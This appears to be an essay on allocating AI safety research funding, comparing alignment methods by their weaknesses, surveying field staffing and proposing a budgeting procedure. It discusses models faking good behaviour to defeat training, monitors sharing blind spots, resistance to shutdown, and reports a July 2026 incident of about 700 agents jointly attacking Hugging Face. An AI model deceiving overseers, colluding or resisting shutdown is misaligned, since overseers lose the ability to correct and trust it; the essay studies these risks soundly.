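| Method | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Work hard to judge | Wrong general lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
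| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the three methods that fit most easily into current training, but they share five weaknesses, so a company that uses all three may have much less protection than it thinks. Debate and representation engineering look like a much better pair because they share only one weakness, the risk that a model learns the wrong general lesson. But Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general system that combined debate with ordinary training, and nobody knows whether debate and representation engineering would work together in practice.

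Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses in the table, but both would probably be expensive or less capable than rival systems. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could pursue such methods because they face less commercial pressure than companies.

The table is a useful first attempt, but funders should treat its entries as judgements based on theory, not as measurements. The article is not always consistent. The text describes iterated amplification as possibly prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as prone to neither. The text also treats high capability as a weakness of Scientist AI, while the table marks this as unclear.

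A simple yes also doesn't show how likely each condition is. A method with five weaknesses that each have a 1% chance of arising may be safer than a method with one weakness that has a 30% chance. New evidence can change these odds. Dung and Mai described collusion as a hypothesis, but in July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face. The agents were not conspiring with a model assigned to supervise them, so the incident does not prove that AI feedback or debate would fail. But funders should now take the risk of collusion more seriously.

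Dung and Mai conclude that a fairly unreliable method can be worth more than a reliable one if it fails under different conditions from the methods already in use. Suppose a developer already has a method with a 40% chance of working. A second method with the same chance adds nothing if it always fails when the first does. An independent method with only a 25% chance raises the chance that at least one works to 55%.

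An analysis of seven alignment training methods deliberately left out monitoring, safety testing and rules for companies, which may differ more from alignment training than the seven methods differ from one another. A developer could therefore gain more by improving its monitoring than by adding another form of feedback. But the gain is smaller if the monitor is a close copy of the model it watches and shares its blind spots.

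### How the field divides its people and money

There is no full account of how much the field spends on each approach. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), a survey of active research, was partly meant to help funders see which work had already received money and how much, but it reports that this "proves to be hard". Anthropic's figure for the share of its computation used for safety does not break that share down by approach.

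An informal estimate from September 2025 put the number of full-time workers at about 600 in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. By these estimates, the non-technical share grew from a quarter to almost half.

Among the technical groups on that list, interpretability organisations had about 120 people in total, and organisations that mainly evaluate models had about 100. Only 11 people were at groups focused on AI control (methods for preventing harm even from a misaligned model), and eight were at groups working on agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason.

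These figures are rough because the estimate relied on web searches and guesses about each group's size, and gave each organisation a single category. For example, it put all 40 people it counted at Anthropic under interpretability, though the company does many other kinds of safety research. It also missed many academics and Chinese researchers. Errors of that size could easily change the order of the larger categories, but they probably do not explain why theory is so small.

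*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025) counts research agendas rather than the people working on them. Its website sorts the agendas by a list of core problems that David Dalrymple published in 2023. It lists 24 agendas that could address the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six that could address that of building a system that accepts correction or shutdown. The review's evaluations section lists 34 papers on measuring capabilities, 13 on autonomy and six on knowledge useful for weapons of mass destruction.

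A problem with many research agendas may still have too few researchers, because one agenda may involve two people and another 50. Some problems also need a few expensive projects rather than many cheap ones. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the subjects. Their survey is better for finding neglected problems than for dividing a budget.

Current research leans more heavily than Krakovna's list towards the assumption that future AI will resemble today's models. MIRI was her example of a group with unusual assumptions, and the 2025 estimate treats its technical research as having ended in 2024. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety (2025)* defends this emphasis on the grounds that powerful systems will probably be largely scaled-up versions of current models, so a safety method that shows no sign of working now is unlikely to work later.

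Focusing safety research on current models makes sense if dangerous AI arrives soon, because developers will have little time to replace their whole approach. But a method that needs a very capable model may fail today and work later. Research on similar models also encourages similar methods, which may then fail together. Funders who favor this focus should still keep some money for work that relies on different assumptions.

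### A procedure for dividing the budget

A developer or foundation could use the following procedure.

1. List the main approaches, including unpopular ones and any that other organisations already fund.
2. Write down what each approach assumes about future AI, when it could be ready and which conditions would defeat it. Give each project a main scenario.
3. Estimate how much risk the next portion of money or computation would remove. Check whether the approach would serve as a backup for existing work or supply a missing part, and reduce its value as a backup if it would fail with the others.
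4. Keep part of the budget in reserve for new ideas, and keep some different methods ready to use.
5. Set dates for review before the work begins, along with events that would trigger an earlier one.

Funders can still pay for large projects in stages. If an approach needs a minimum amount of money before it can work, funders should either provide that amount or not fund the approach.

In an invented example, a developer has money to improve either its alignment training or its monitoring, and either one would be enough to prevent a disaster if it worked. Training works 60% of the time under ordinary conditions and monitoring works 20% of the time, independently of each other. The extra money would raise training to 66% or monitoring to 24%. Spending it on training would add 4.8 percentage points to the chance of preventing a disaster, while spending it on monitoring would add 1.6.

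Suppose the model might learn to fake good behaviour. If it does, training fails however much the developer spends, but monitoring still works 20% of the time, or 24% with the extra money.

| Chance that the model fakes good behaviour | Gain from more training | Gain from more monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.8 points | 1.6 points |
| 20% | 3.8 points | 2.1 points |
| 60% | 1.9 points | 3.0 points |

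Monitoring becomes the better choice when the chance of such deception is above about 44%. The developer has to guess that chance, and experts disagree about it, so two careful funders could follow the same procedure and spend the money in opposite ways. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable models to deceive their developers, and would presumably put the chance high. Barak expects deceptive tendencies to cause visible accidents first, giving developers time to repair them.

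Estimates of marginal returns are also uncertain, and specialists have reason to be optimistic about their own subject. A funder can ask supporters and critics of each approach for separate estimates and see how the allocation changes. If an approach gets a large share under every plausible estimate, the funder can be fairly confident in funding it. If its share ranges from 5% to 50% depending on the estimate, an experiment that narrows the disagreement may be a better use of the next grant than funding that approach or its alternatives.

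Keeping a reserve also reduces the results of current research. Under the square-root rule, holding back 20 of 100 units from a single approach reduces its results by about 11%. If the funder later finds a different approach that is just as productive, spending the reserve there adds much more than was lost. The reserve is worthwhile if the chance of finding such an approach is above about 24%, even if the money would otherwise go unused. In practice, the funder could still spend it on the original approach, so a lower chance would be enough.

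A developer cannot get a new safety method at short notice just by spending more money. Dung and Mai give the example of training methods designed to produce systems that do not resist shutdown. If resistance to shutdown became a serious problem, having an alternative ready would help a developer only if researchers had already tested it on capable models. The developer would also need to know whether the alternative would work with its existing methods. Debate and iterated amplification, for example, assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, whereas current models learn most of their abilities before alignment training starts.

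Review dates, like test dates, should depend on progress in AI as well as the calendar. For example, a developer could also review its portfolio before training a much more capable model. The July attack should have prompted a review even at companies whose agents took no part. It raised the chance that many agents would cooperate against their overseers, which is a reason to rely less on AI systems to check one another and more on methods that work without the systems' cooperation.
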